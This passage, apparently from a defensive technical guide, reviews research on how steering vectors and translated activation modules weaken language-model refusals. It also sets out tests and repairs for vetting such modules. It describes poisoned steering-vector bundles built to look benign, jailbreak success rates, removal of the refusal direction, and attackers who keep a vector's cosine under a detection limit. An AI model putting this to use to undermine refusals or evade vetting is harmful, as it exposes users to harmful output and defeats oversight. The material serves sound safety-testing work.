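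Steering vectors gave uneven results. For each of a set of European languages, Chen and colleagues used 100 pairs of sentences to compute a vector that moved a Gemma model's answers from English into that language. They then translated the vector for the other Gemma model and tried it on 163 prompts, none of which asked for the language. The translated vectors worked on average. For some languages they did about as well as vectors computed directly in that model, while for others they had almost no effect. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions did less well.

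They saw a similar split in GPT-2 when they broke its activations down into individual features. Features that track sentence structure carried over fairly consistently, while those that track meaning tended to carry over either well or badly. Harmfulness is a matter of meaning, so a good average over many features or languages is weak evidence that a vector for refusing harmful requests will carry over.

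There is some direct evidence on safety-related vectors. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a linear map A to the vectors that two models use to score output tokens, sampling 100,000 tokens. They then steered the larger model with a translated vector:

h′ = h + αAv

Lee and colleagues moved vectors for refusal, sycophancy, a model's willingness to accept changes to its goals and four other behaviours from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version. Each test question offered two answers, and they measured how likely the model was to pick the one that showed the behaviour. In most cases, the translated vector shifted the larger model's choices in much the same way as its own vector did. But one of the refusal questions is whether there is a God, and the "refusing" answer is that the model has no personal beliefs,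 which is very different from deciding whether to help with a crime. Chen and colleagues mention 2025 work by Oozeer and colleagues that also explored moving interventions between models for safety purposes. None of this work replaces testing the translated vector on harmful requests in the model that will use it.

The studies by Chen and Lee stay within families of models. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, crossed them, with five teacher models and four smaller students. A linear map W translated the teacher's activation, and they mixed it into the student's:

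h′ = (1 − α)h + αWh(teacher)

They also rescaled the translated activation to match the length of the student's own activation. The test used questions that the teacher had answered correctly and the student had not. Across the 20 pairs, the intervention corrected 14 to 50 percent of the student's mistakes on a set of questions about common misconceptions, and 8.5 to 43.3 percent on school arithmetic. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best result from 128 combinations of layers and strengths. On arithmetic, mixing in a quarter of the teacher's activation nearly always worked best, and using 80 percent or more corrected nothing, so the translated activation could improve the student's answers but could not replace the student's own activation.

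A map's fit to the student's activations also did not predict how many mistakes it corrected (correlation −0.07), and the fit depended on the subject. Armstrong and colleagues measured fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a map no better than always guessing the average activation, and negative for a worse one. At one fixed depth, maps trained on the misconception questions averaged 0.34 on new questions of that kind and −3.83 on arithmetic. Maps trained on arithmetic averaged 0.26 on arithmetic and −1.73 on the misconception questions. The fit collapsed in both directions for all 20 pairs. This is perhaps the most worrying of these results for safety, because a developer will probably train a map on ordinary requests, while attackers send unusual ones.

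### The pre-registered injection study

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, wrote down the criteria for success before running each test, which makes it harder to search for a favourable result afterwards. The study, last revised in November 2026, used four open models with up to 7 billion parameters and had two relevant stages.

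In the first stage, a small trained network translated the sender's activation for a question into the receiver's space. The translation succeeded if it lay closer to the receiver's own activation for that question than to its activations for 19 others, which would happen 5 percent of the time by chance. In the second stage, the receiver was given only the prompt "Answer:", and the translated activation replaced its own at the last token, in a middle layer. The receiver then generated 25 tokens. Cárdenas Piepereit converted this text back into an activation and checked whether the nearest of the 20 questions was the one given to the sender. As a control, the receiver was also given the translated activation for a wrong question.

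| Sender and receiver | Right activation found | Same, untrained map | Output matched the question | Same, wrong question injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 5% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 15% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 5% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to FLAN-T5 | 5% | 5% | Not tested | Not tested |

The translation looked about equally good for three pairs but affected the output in only one, and an assessor could not have identified that pair from the first stage. Possible reasons for the failures with Mistral-7B include its size, its lack of instruction training, the choice of layer and the compression of its weights to 4 bits, but the study's results don't show which of these apply.

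This experiment is very small. The 23.3 percent is 7 successes in 30 trials, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10 to 40 percent. After correction for testing three pairs, p = 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The 30 trials used only ten questions, each run with three random seeds, so the seven successes could come from as few as three questions. Even if all 30 trials were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 10 percent, so the zeros don't show that an injected activation is harmless to Mistral-7B.

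The successful pair transferred the general topic of a question more than its specific content. After the sender read a question about the square of 9, the receiver wrote about the area of a triangle. After a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle, the receiver wrote about how many legs animals have. Systems that train a link between two models' KV caches may transfer much more, so they need their own tests.

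### Checks before trusting a translated module

An assessor should start by replacing the trained map with a random one of the same shape and rerunning the tests. The random map's output should have the same typical length as the trained map's, because a large enough disturbance changes any model's answers. If the module works nearly as well with the random map, its effect doesn't come from the translation. The tests should cover both the final output and the match between activations. In the injection study, the untrained map served as a control only for the match. This comparison can't reveal every problem, though. A random map would have failed on the colour patches that Smith and colleagues used, which would have made the trained map look trustworthy.

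The wrong-input control keeps the trained map but gives the host model a translated activation from a different input. The effect should disappear or change to fit that other input. If the answers improve just as much, the module is having the same general effect on every request, and the assessor should treat it like a steering vector. Using many wrong inputs is better than using a single fixed one, as the injection study did, because a single input may be unusual. The same control would show how many of the corrections in the study by Armstrong and colleagues depended on what the teacher had computed for each question. A translated steering vector has no input to swap, so the fair comparison is with a translated vector of the same length for an unrelated behaviour.

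Finally, the assessor should run the same inputs through both models and compare translated with native activations at the write point. A single similarity score is not enough. For one pair of models, Cárdenas Piepereit found that centred kernel alignment, a popular index, gave untrained networks about 0.8 and trained ones less than 0.02, apparently because a few very large values dominated the score. The first token can cause the same problem and should be left out of any average. A more useful test is to train a classifier to distinguish translated from native activations and try it on new inputs. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier can't tell them apart, and one near 1 means the host model is working with states it doesn't normally produce.

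A module that changes a model's behaviour has to change its activations, so a visible difference doesn't prove harm. Testers should check whether the monitor still works by running both the native and translated activations through it at the threshold in actual use. If the monitor flags a harmful request in its native form but misses the translated form, the map is unsafe to use with that monitor, however good the model's answers are. The test inputs should include harmful requests and kinds of text absent from the map's training data, because a map can fit one subject well and fail completely on another.

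## Measuring what a well-meant module does to refusals

A module built for an innocent purpose, such as making the host model answer in JSON, may also make the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured this side effect with steering vectors. They tested open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, so the effect may be stronger or weaker in today's leading models.

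The studies use "percent" in two senses. An attack success rate that rises from 20 to 30 percent has risen by 10 percentage points, or by 50 percent relative to its starting value. Changes below are in percentage points unless labeled relative.

### Random directions

The simplest experiment uses random vectors, which have no meaning. In *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025, last revised in February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues added such vectors to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B. They tested the models on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests.

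For the main test, they drew 1,000 random directions and added each one at a middle layer, to every token except a few special markers. The vectors had length one, and the strength α was c times the average length of the activations at that layer, with c at 0.75 for Llama and 0.5 for the other two models. At this strength, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell by less than 1 percent. Yet Llama complied in 4.6 percent of all combinations of request and direction, and Qwen in 3.8 percent. Random steering raised harmful compliance from 0 to between 1 and 13 percent, depending on the model and the prompt. Llama complied most often with requests about fraud, at 13 percent, while the rate for sexual content and for economic harm was 0.1 percent.

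The judge was another language model, which counted incoherent answers as safe. When people checked 100 answers it had called harmful, they disagreed with it on only six, so a lenient judge doesn't explain these results.

Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into recognisable concepts. Of 1,000 features, 817 made the model comply with at least one of the 100 requests. The most effective one, which represents verbs that express possibility, worked on 35. The researchers describe such features as 1 to 4 points more dangerous than random directions, but that comparison rests on a single request about bomb-making. Over all 100 requests, the average compliance rate was 4.6 percent for both kinds of vector, and 353 features worked on at least five requests, compared with 387 random directions. A figure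 caption gives 668 features instead of 353. The two tests used different layers, so the comparison is rough. A harmless label on a vector is no evidence that the vector is safe, but there's little sign that these features are much more dangerous than random directions.

### Vectors for compliance, formatting and character traits

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested two vectors that a company might want. They computed a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and a willing reply, and a JSON vector from questions with and without a request for JSON. Both worked as intended. In Gemma 7B, for example, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless prompts from 18 to 1 percent, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 69 to 81 percent.

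They then sent the models 400 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, another public test set. The compliance vector raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B from 2 to 38.5 percent. The JSON vector, which has nothing to do with safety, raised the rate on Llama 2 7B from 0 to 11.5 percent.

Jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals, also became more effective. One automated attack rewrites each harmful request until the model complies. Against Llama 2 7B, it succeeded 77 percent of the time without steering, 88.75 percent with the JSON vector and 95 percent with the compliance vector. Xiong and colleagues tried two other attacks on only 50 requests. For one, the JSON vector raised the success rate from 10 to 14 percent, which is two extra successes and could easily be chance. They write in one place that success rates rose by up to 99 percent and in another that they rose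 to nearly 99 percent, so the individual figures are a better guide than either summary. The conference version of *Steering Externalities* extends the finding to vectors for truthfulness and reasoning.

Both of these vectors weakened refusals, but others strengthen them. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and a willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. They tried each vector at several positive and negative strengths in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used the 100 JailbreakBench requests in three versions: plain, with an instruction to begin the answer with a given sentence, and with a ban on apologies and disclaimers.

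Steering usually changed the attack success rate on plain requests by less than 15 percentage points. On the two altered versions, it often raised the rate by more than 30 points. Changes across the whole study ranged from −50 to +57 points. Li and colleagues write these differences between two rates with a percent sign, but they are percentage points.

A trait's name did not reliably predict its effect on attacks. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks easier, as expected, but steering towards coordination with other AIs made them harder. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also lowered attack success, and it made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. A lower attack success rate can therefore mean the model has become less useful, so testers need to measure false refusals as well. *SteeringControl* (2025), a comparison of five steering methods on Qwen 2.5 7B and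 Llama 3.1 8B, likewise found that results depend on the combination of method, model and target behaviour.

### When the ordinary safety test still passes

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering can reduce this over-refusal. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) compared five steering methods on four models to see what else steering changes. In the main experiment, the training examples also included harmful requests paired with refusals, so the methods could learn to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

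Most of the methods reduced over-refusal, and fluency, general knowledge and mathematics held up in nearly every case. To measure safety, Goyal and Daumé had Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, score the answers, first to plain harmful requests and then to 2,500 combinations of 100 requests with 25 jailbreak prompts. In the table, 100 would mean that no answer was harmful, and each range covers the five methods:

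| Model | Plain: before steering | Plain: change in points | Jailbreaks: before steering | Jailbreaks: change in points | Jailbreaks: relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | −10 to +1 | 55 | −30 to −19 | −55% to −35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88 | −3 to +5 | 60 | −18 to −5 | −30% to −8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95 | −8 to +1 | 92 | −15 to −8 | −16% to −9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92 | +4 | 60 | −16 to −10 | −27% to −17% |

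An operator who tested only plain requests would have approved most of these vectors. Gemma even looked slightly safer after steering. For Llama 3.1 8B, Goyal and Daumé report a relative drop of 35 to 55 percent in jailbreak resistance, which is a loss of 19 to 30 percentage points.

They suggest that jailbreak text makes the model's activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one. In a two-dimensional plot of activations from one layer of Qwen, disguised harmful requests lay much closer to harmless ones than plain harmful requests did. If so, a vector that makes the model more willing to answer borderline requests would also affect the disguised ones. This is plausible, but a plot of one layer in one model is weak evidence.

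### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. If a model refuses when its activation extends far enough along the refusal direction r̂, adding αv changes that distance by α(v·r̂). A vector that points partly against r̂ makes refusal less likely, whatever its purpose. In the two-number model, where the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), adding (−2, 1) changes the distance by −0.4. The cosine similarity between the added vector and the refusal direction is only −0.18, so even a vector that is mostly unrelated to refusal can make refusal less likely.

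To test this, they compared each vector's cosine similarity with its effect on attack success. For requests that dictated the first sentence of the answer, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. Each correlation uses only nine vectors, but the pattern is consistent. The exception, Qwen 3B, had a correlation of 0.15 but followed the pattern on the other two versions of the requests.

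The overlap causes some of the damage it correlates with, but removing it leaves most of the damage in place. When Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part from the vectors, the average effect on attack success shrank by only 11 to 25 percent in relative terms, depending on the model. In Qwen 14B, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points on the requests with a dictated first sentence. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, as other researchers had found, and that later layers may recreate the part they removed. A vector's overlap with r̂ may also partly reflect overlap with those other directions, which would explain why it predicts the damage so well even though removing it repairs so little.

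One of Goyal and Daumé's five methods supports the same conclusion. It learns separate directions for over-refusal and genuine refusal, then makes the first perpendicular to the second before using it. Using the adjusted direction still reduced resistance to jailbreaks by 9 to 25 points.

This explanation works least well for random directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Korznikov and colleagues measured an average of 0.027 for the 30 most harmful features, also close to zero. They conclude that steering must interfere with refusal in a more complicated way. Their results on single requests support this, because a vector that made the model comply with one request usually failed on others. If every vector only pushed the model along one refusal scale, a vector strong enough for a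 difficult request should also work on easier ones.

Korznikov and colleagues averaged random vectors that had each made a model comply with the same request, one it would otherwise refuse. On the other 99 requests, the averaged vector was about four times as effective as an ordinary random vector, though in Qwen 32B it was less effective than an ordinary one. Averaging cancels whatever the vectors don't have in common, so the successful ones probably share a small component that affects refusal. That component need not lie along the standard refusal direction.

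### The first words of the answer

Xiong and colleagues look at the output instead. A model usually refuses if its response begins with "I can't help" and answers if it begins with "Here is". A vector that changes the probabilities of the first few tokens can therefore change the whole response, even if it has little direct effect on later tokens.

They took 125 harmful answers written by another model and compared the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models at every position. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For both vectors and in both models, the divergence was highest over the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off.

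This shows where the predictions changed, but not that the change caused the harmful answers. A JSON vector should change the first token of any answer, harmful or not, because a JSON object begins with a brace. Li and Kasneci (2026) provide better evidence in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*. They corrected steering vectors by restoring the probabilities of typical refusal words in the first four tokens, and attack success fell sharply. The opening of the answer clearly matters, at least for the character traits they tested.

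Some harmful answers don't fit this account. When Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama with a feature for brand identity, one answer began with a disclaimer about not really writing a scam email, then included one. Other answers presented the harmful content as fiction. Evidently, steering can also weaken refusal after a cautious opening.

Xiong and colleagues also report that steering moved harmful requests towards harmless ones in a plot of Llama 3 8B's activations. About 61 percent crossed the line dividing the two groups with the compliance vector, and 58 percent with the JSON vector. On another set of harmful requests, the compliance vector cut the model's refusals from 86 to 30 percent, while the JSON vector cut them only to 83 percent. The share of requests that crossed the line is nearly the same for both vectors, so it can't explain the large difference in refusals.

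| Result | Does overlap with the refusal direction explain it? | Does a shift in the first tokens explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Character traits raise or lower attack success | Partly; it predicts the effect well, but removing it repairs little | Probably in part, since correcting the first four tokens helps |
| Compliance vector weakens refusals | Probably, because the vector is a reversed refusal vector | Probably |
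| JSON vector weakens refusals | Not measured | Possibly, but the format itself also changes the first tokens |
| Over-refusal vectors weaken resistance to jailbreaks | Not fully; a perpendicular vector also did so | Not measured |
| Random directions break some refusals | No, their overlap is close to zero | Not measured |

Neither explanation is good enough to replace testing. A strongly negative cosine similarity is a useful warning, but one near zero doesn't show that a vector is safe.

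### Steering methods designed to leave refusals intact

The simplest fix is to include harmful requests when computing the vector. Xiong and colleagues computed one from 50 harmless prompts paired with willing replies and 50 harmful prompts paired with refusals. In their test on Llama 3 8B, the original compliance vector raised attack success on plain requests from 4 to 36 percent, while the new one raised it only to 5 percent. Under the rewriting attack, the rate was 73 percent without steering, 93 percent with the original vector and 76 percent with the new one. The new vector did little for helpfulness, though, reducing refusals of harmless prompts only from 2 to 1 in 100. Goyal and Daumé also included harmful examples and still saw large losses under jailbreaks, so a good result in one model doesn't show that the method works in general.

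Li and Kasneci learn which part of a vector does the damage. They search for a direction whose removal from the vector restores refusals, subject to two conditions: the intended effect must stay nearly the same, and harmless requests must not meet more refusals than before. They score the loss of refusal at each of the first four tokens as

Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s))

The sum runs over a short list of refusal words s, where p is a word's probability under the unsteered model and q is its probability under the steered one. If steering lowers the probability of the only likely refusal word from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is 0.9 × ln(1.5), or about 0.36. If steering raises it to 0.95, the score is slightly negative, so the search can make a model refuse harmful requests more often than it originally did.

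They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness against plain requests and six kinds of attack, three of which the search had not seen. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent, with the worst case in brackets:

| Condition | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 (43.5) | 9.0 (20.6) | 1.5 (4.7) |
| Original vector | 35.0 (63.5) | 26.8 (59.5) | 12.5 (51.2) |
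| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 (61.4) | 18.8 (35.9) | 10.8 (51.4) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 (29.5) | 7.5 (20.3) | 2.3 (8.3) |

These are the best results of any repair covered here. An average alone can mislead, though, since the original vector raised Llama's average by 11 points but its worst case by more than 46. Even the repaired vector left Llama somewhat easier to attack than it was without steering. *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) also optimises a replacement vector, by matching reference behaviour on two sets of prompts. An operator who uses a repaired vector should test it like any other, because the repair depends on the prompts and strengths used to find it.

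### Running the test

The test compares the host model with and without the module, and adds a control that shows whether the module's particular direction matters.

1. Run the same prompts with and without the module. Keep the system prompt, the sampling settings and the judge the same.
2. Replace the module's vector with a random one of equal length, at the same layer and token positions. Repeat this with 20 or more random vectors, because their effects differ widely.
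3. Use plain harmful requests, the same requests with several kinds of jailbreak, and harmless requests that sound harmful.
4. Repeat everything at several strengths, including some above the one planned for use.
5. Read a sample of the answers, including some that the judge called safe.

Suppose the insurance company from the earlier example tests its bullet-point vector on 300 plain harmful requests. The model complies with 3 without the vector and 15 with it, because 13 refusals have turned into answers and 1 answer into a refusal. The attack success rate has risen from 1 to 5 percent. If the vector had no effect, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 would occur about 0.2 percent of the time. Comparing the same prompts with and without the vector detects smaller effects than comparing two separate sets of prompts.

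If the random vectors lead to 5 harmful answers on average, most of the damage comes from the direction of the bullet-point vector, and the company should repair or replace that vector. If they lead to 14, almost any change of that size would do similar damage, and using a lower strength or a different layer is more likely to help. Xiong and colleagues compared steered models only with unsteered ones, so it isn't clear how much of the JSON vector's effect comes from its direction.

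Testing at a single strength can miss a module's effect on refusals. On one request about bomb-making, Korznikov and colleagues found that Falcon's compliance under random steering peaked at 3 percent at strength c = 0.75, then fell because stronger steering made the answers incoherent. Llama's compliance reached 18 percent at c = 2, the highest strength they tried. A low compliance rate at high strength may therefore reflect incoherent answers rather than refusals.

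The rate also depends on how incoherent answers are counted. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are harmful and 20 are incoherent. Korznikov and colleagues would count the incoherent ones as safe and report 10 percent, while Li and colleagues would leave them out and report 12.5 percent. The choice of judge can matter even more. Xiong and colleagues used two judges to measure how often Llama 3 8B refused harmful requests. Adding the compliance vector lowered the refusal rate from 25 to 11 percent according to one judge, and from 86 to 30 percent according to the other.

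The same test works for other modules with some changes. For a controller or an adapter, the random vector should match the length of what the module writes at each token. All four studies concern steering vectors, so their figures can't be applied to an image encoder. The encoder's operator should send the same text requests to the original language model, to the combined model without an image, and to the combined model with a blank or unrelated picture. Comparing the first two shows whether training the connection changed the host model's weights for the worse, and comparing the last two shows whether the presence of an image weakens refusals. Requests that place the harmful content in the picture need a separate test.

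Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests whenever the vector, the layers or the strength changes.

### How many prompts are enough

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

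p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 100 prompts, the limit is about 3 percent. A tester who runs all of JailbreakBench and sees no harmful answer therefore can't rule out that the model complies with 1 in 40 such requests. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent takes 299 prompts without a failure, and ruling out 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. If there is one failure, ruling out 1 percent takes about 470 prompts.

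A tester needs even more prompts to compare two failure rates when the unsteered model already fails sometimes. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 percent, the tester needs about 200 prompts in each condition if the conditions use different prompts, and usually fewer if they use the same ones. The smaller attack experiments by Xiong and colleagues used 50 requests, too few to detect such a change reliably.

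These calculations assume that the prompts are independent and resemble what the system will face. Combining 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreaks gives 2,500 prompts, but they provide less information than 2,500 unrelated prompts would because they reuse the same requests and jailbreaks. Adding new topics and jailbreaks is more useful than rewording existing ones.

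## Vetting a steering vector from an outside source

The vectors in the last section weakened refusals by accident, but a stranger may design one to do so and make sure that it looks normal in the tests a user is likely to run. People already share steering vectors. Aidakhmetov and colleagues list ready-made ones for Llama 3, Mixtral and other open models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, though they say this is still done on a small scale compared with the sharing of whole models.

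A fixed vector is the easiest outside module to check, because it can't stay inactive during tests and then act only on certain inputs. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most work. The invented insurance company could apply all of them to the bullet-point vector it downloaded.

### The poisoned bundles

Aidakhmetov and colleagues built poisoned downloads that are a good test of these checks. The attacker replaces a few words in the example texts with similar ones, changing about 4 to 6 percent of the editable tokens, and leaves the instruction that names the advertised feature unchanged. The vector computed from these texts points partly against the refusal direction, so adding it weakens refusals.

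Each download, or bundle, contained the vector, its recommended strength and 20 pairs of texts. Before poisoning, one text in each pair asked for the feature, and the other was the same prompt without that request. The four features were answers in Spanish, in French, in lower case and with bold text. The researchers paired each feature with two host models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and poisoned each of the eight combinations three times. A run took about ten minutes on one data-centre GPU.

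At the recommended strength, the poisoned vectors made the models comply with 20 to 55 percent of 100 harmful requests, averaged over the three runs. With unpoisoned vectors at the same strength, compliance stayed below 11 percent in seven of the eight combinations and reached 25 percent in the other, the lower-case vector for Gemma. Poisoning raised compliance by 19 to 51 percentage points.

### Checking the file and its texts

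Checking a hash or a signature takes seconds, and a hash that the company recorded at approval would reveal a later swap. Neither check shows that the original file was safe, because an attacker can publish and sign a poisoned file as easily as a clean one. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), a paper on malicious model weights, points out that safe file formats and file scanners also leave a gap, since they address only code that runs when the file is loaded, not how the model behaves afterwards.

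Recomputing the vector from its 40 short texts also takes little compute, but the poisoned bundles pass this check because their vectors do come from the poisoned texts. Recomputing is still worthwhile because it forces an attacker to hide the harm in text that others can read. Without that constraint, a vector can do far more damage. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a blog post about a related paper, reports vectors that made the same two models comply with 93 to 97 percent of harmful requests. The company should be much more suspicious of a vector that comes without its texts.

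The wording of the poisoned texts is mostly ordinary. Typical changes replace "letter" with "message" or "short" with "concise", though a few are odder, such as "recipe" becoming "receipt". Each bundle has about 120 changes, or three per text. Aidakhmetov and colleagues say the texts read as plausible paraphrases, but they didn't test this on human readers.

The closest evidence comes from *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), which tested other word-swapping attacks. People suspected that a computer had altered 60 percent of the altered texts and 21 percent of the originals. If those rates applied here, a reader would suspect about 24 of 40 poisoned texts and 9 of 40 honest ones. Counting the suspected texts in a bundle would then be much more informative than judging any one text.

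An automated comparison might detect tampering better than reading the texts. In an untampered bundle of this kind, the two texts in a pair are identical once the instruction is removed. The attack changes the two texts separately, so a program that deletes the instruction and compares what remains should find many mismatches. The study doesn't include this check, and an attacker could evade it by publishing two sets of texts that were never supposed to match.

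Screening the texts with a language model caught few of the poisoned ones. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, to flag texts that seemed harmful or tampered with, and it flagged 17 of the 960 poisoned texts. It could follow the instructions, since it flagged all 128 plainly harmful prompts and none of 448 harmless or unaltered texts. Eleven of the 17 came from one prompt about explaining a refrigerator to a ten-year-old, where a swap had turned the refrigerator into something like a bartender. The model was reacting to phrases that sounded bad by accident, and most of the poisoned texts didn't contain any.

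The company would judge whole bundles, so it could reject any bundle with even one flagged text. That helps somewhat, but the 17 flags fell in at most 17 of the 24 bundles, so at least seven had no flag. An attacker can also run the same screen before publishing and replace any text it flags. A newer model that sees both texts of a pair might do better.

### Trying the vector out

The natural next step is to try the advertised feature on ordinary requests. In six of the eight combinations, the poisoned vector produced the feature at a rate within 7 percentage points of the unpoisoned one's. In the other two, it made Gemma answer in Spanish 11 points more often and Llama use lower case 8 points more often. A user comparing two downloads could therefore prefer the poisoned one.

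This trial does catch a vector that doesn't work. Gemma's lower-case vector produced lower case in only 14 percent of answers even before poisoning, so a careful user would have rejected it anyway. Checking the vector's length doesn't help much either, because in seven combinations the poisoned vector was between 0.96 and 1.20 times as long as the unpoisoned one.

A small test with harmful requests is enough to raise suspicion of the poisoning. If a vector makes the model comply with 20 percent of harmful requests, the lowest rate in the study, the chance of seeing no harmful answer in 20 independent requests is about 1 percent. One or two harmful answers don't prove that anyone tampered with the texts, since vectors made from untampered texts can cause them too, but the cause doesn't matter for the decision to deploy. The company should run the full comparison from the previous section,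 including jailbreaks.

The test has to apply the vector the same way the live system does. Aidakhmetov and colleagues usually added their vectors only while the model read the prompt, but they also tried adding two of the poisoned ones during the answer. In those tests, the Spanish vector still made Gemma comply with 43 percent of harmful requests at a strength of 1.5 instead of 3, and the lower-case vector made Llama comply with 40 percent at 1.75 instead of 2. A low recommended strength therefore doesn't show that a vector is safe if the server applies it at every token.

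### Measuring the angle to the refusal direction

The last check looks at the vector itself. It requires the host model's refusal direction. Computing that direction is some work the first time, but checking another vector at the same layer then takes a single calculation:

cosine = (v·r̂) / ‖v‖

Here r̂ is the unit vector in the anti-refusal direction, so a positive cosine means the steering vector pushes against refusal. The unpoisoned vectors had cosines between −0.10 and 0.10. The poisoned ones averaged 0.22 to 0.59, depending on the combination, so in this study a limit of 0.15 would have separated the averages.

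The same direction offers a repair, which subtracts the part of the vector that lies along it:

v(repaired) = v − (v·r̂)r̂

Suppose v = (4, 3) and r̂ = (0, 1). The product v·r̂ is 3 and the length of v is 5, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. Subtracting 3r̂ from v leaves (4, 0). The cosine with r̂ is now zero, and the first component, which carries the advertised feature in this example, is unchanged.

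Arditi and colleagues turned off refusal by applying the same formula to the model's activations. Here the formula changes only the downloaded vector, before it reaches the model, and leaves the model's own refusal signal alone. The repaired vector has a length of 4, down from 5. Li and Kasneci rescale their repaired vectors to the original length, which would give (5, 0) and make the feature stronger. Either version needs to be tested again at the strength planned for use.

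The repair lowered the attack success rate of the poisoned vectors by 9 to 51 percentage points. On average, it closed about 82 percent of the gap in that rate between the poisoned and honest vectors. For example, if the rate were 5 percent for an honest vector and 45 percent for a poisoned one, closing that much of the gap would lower the poisoned vector's rate to about 12 percent. The share of harmless answers with the advertised feature changed by at most 9 points. The repair had almost no effect on honest vectors, so the company would lose little by using it on every vector it downloads.

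### An attacker who knows the limit

An attacker who knows that users measure the cosine can try to keep it low. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this on one combination, the lower-case vector for Llama, by repeating the attack with a limit on the cosine. The last column gives the share of the original increase in attack success that the attacker kept:

| Vector | Average cosine with the anti-refusal direction | Attack success | Increase kept |
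|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.007 | 4.3% | – |
| Poisoned, no limit | 0.48 | 55% | 100% |
| Poisoned, limit of 0.10 | At most 0.10 | 5.7% | 3% |
| Poisoned, limit of 0.30 | 0.21 | 8.3% | 8% |

The limit of 0.10 worked very well here. The result for 0.30 is less convincing because the attack reached a cosine of only 0.21, well below the limit. In another combination, poisoned vectors with an average cosine of 0.22 raised attack success by at least 19 points. The recommended strength there was 3 or 4, compared with 2 for the lower-case vector. Since the push against refusal also grows with the strength and the vector's length, an operator should limit the product α(v·r̂), not only the angle.

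A limit chosen for one model may be wrong for another. Li and colleagues fitted a line for each model relating a vector's cosine to its effect on attack success. When the request dictated the first sentence of the answer, each 0.1 increase in cosine against refusal was associated with about 4 more points of attack success per unit of strength in Llama 2 7B, 13 in Qwen 7B and 19 in Qwen 32B. The comparison is rough because a unit of strength doesn't push every model equally hard, but it's still a reason not to apply a limit tested on an 8-billion-parameter model to a much larger one.

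A small cosine with the anti-refusal direction is not enough to approve a vector, as the random directions that Korznikov and colleagues tested also show. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a vector that gives the model a compliant personality. Its cosine with the anti-refusal direction was only 0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B, but it cut refusals of 313 harmful prompts from 97.4 to 1.6 percent. The steering was so strong that more than half of the answers were incoherent or otherwise broken, but the model still complied with 42 percent of the prompts.

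### Why the repair may work less well elsewhere

In tests by Li and colleagues and by Li and Kasneci, the same repair left most of the damage from vectors made with good intentions in place. It probably works better on poisoned vectors because most of their harm comes from one known direction, r̂, which the attack targeted and the defence then removed.

A real defender wouldn't know which direction the attacker had used. A cosine of 0.5 was typical between the refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared. If the defender's direction has that cosine with the attacker's, and the rest of the steering vector overlaps with neither, removing the defender's direction takes away only a quarter (0.5²) of the harmful component. The defender can do better by computing directions from several kinds of harmful request and checking the vector against each.

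Even that may not be enough, because an attacker could aim at a refusal direction the defender hasn't measured. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions that control refusal independently of one another. They also showed that two directions at right angles can still affect each other once the model processes them further. The test with a cosine limit doesn't cover attacks on other directions, because its attacker kept aiming at the original r̂.

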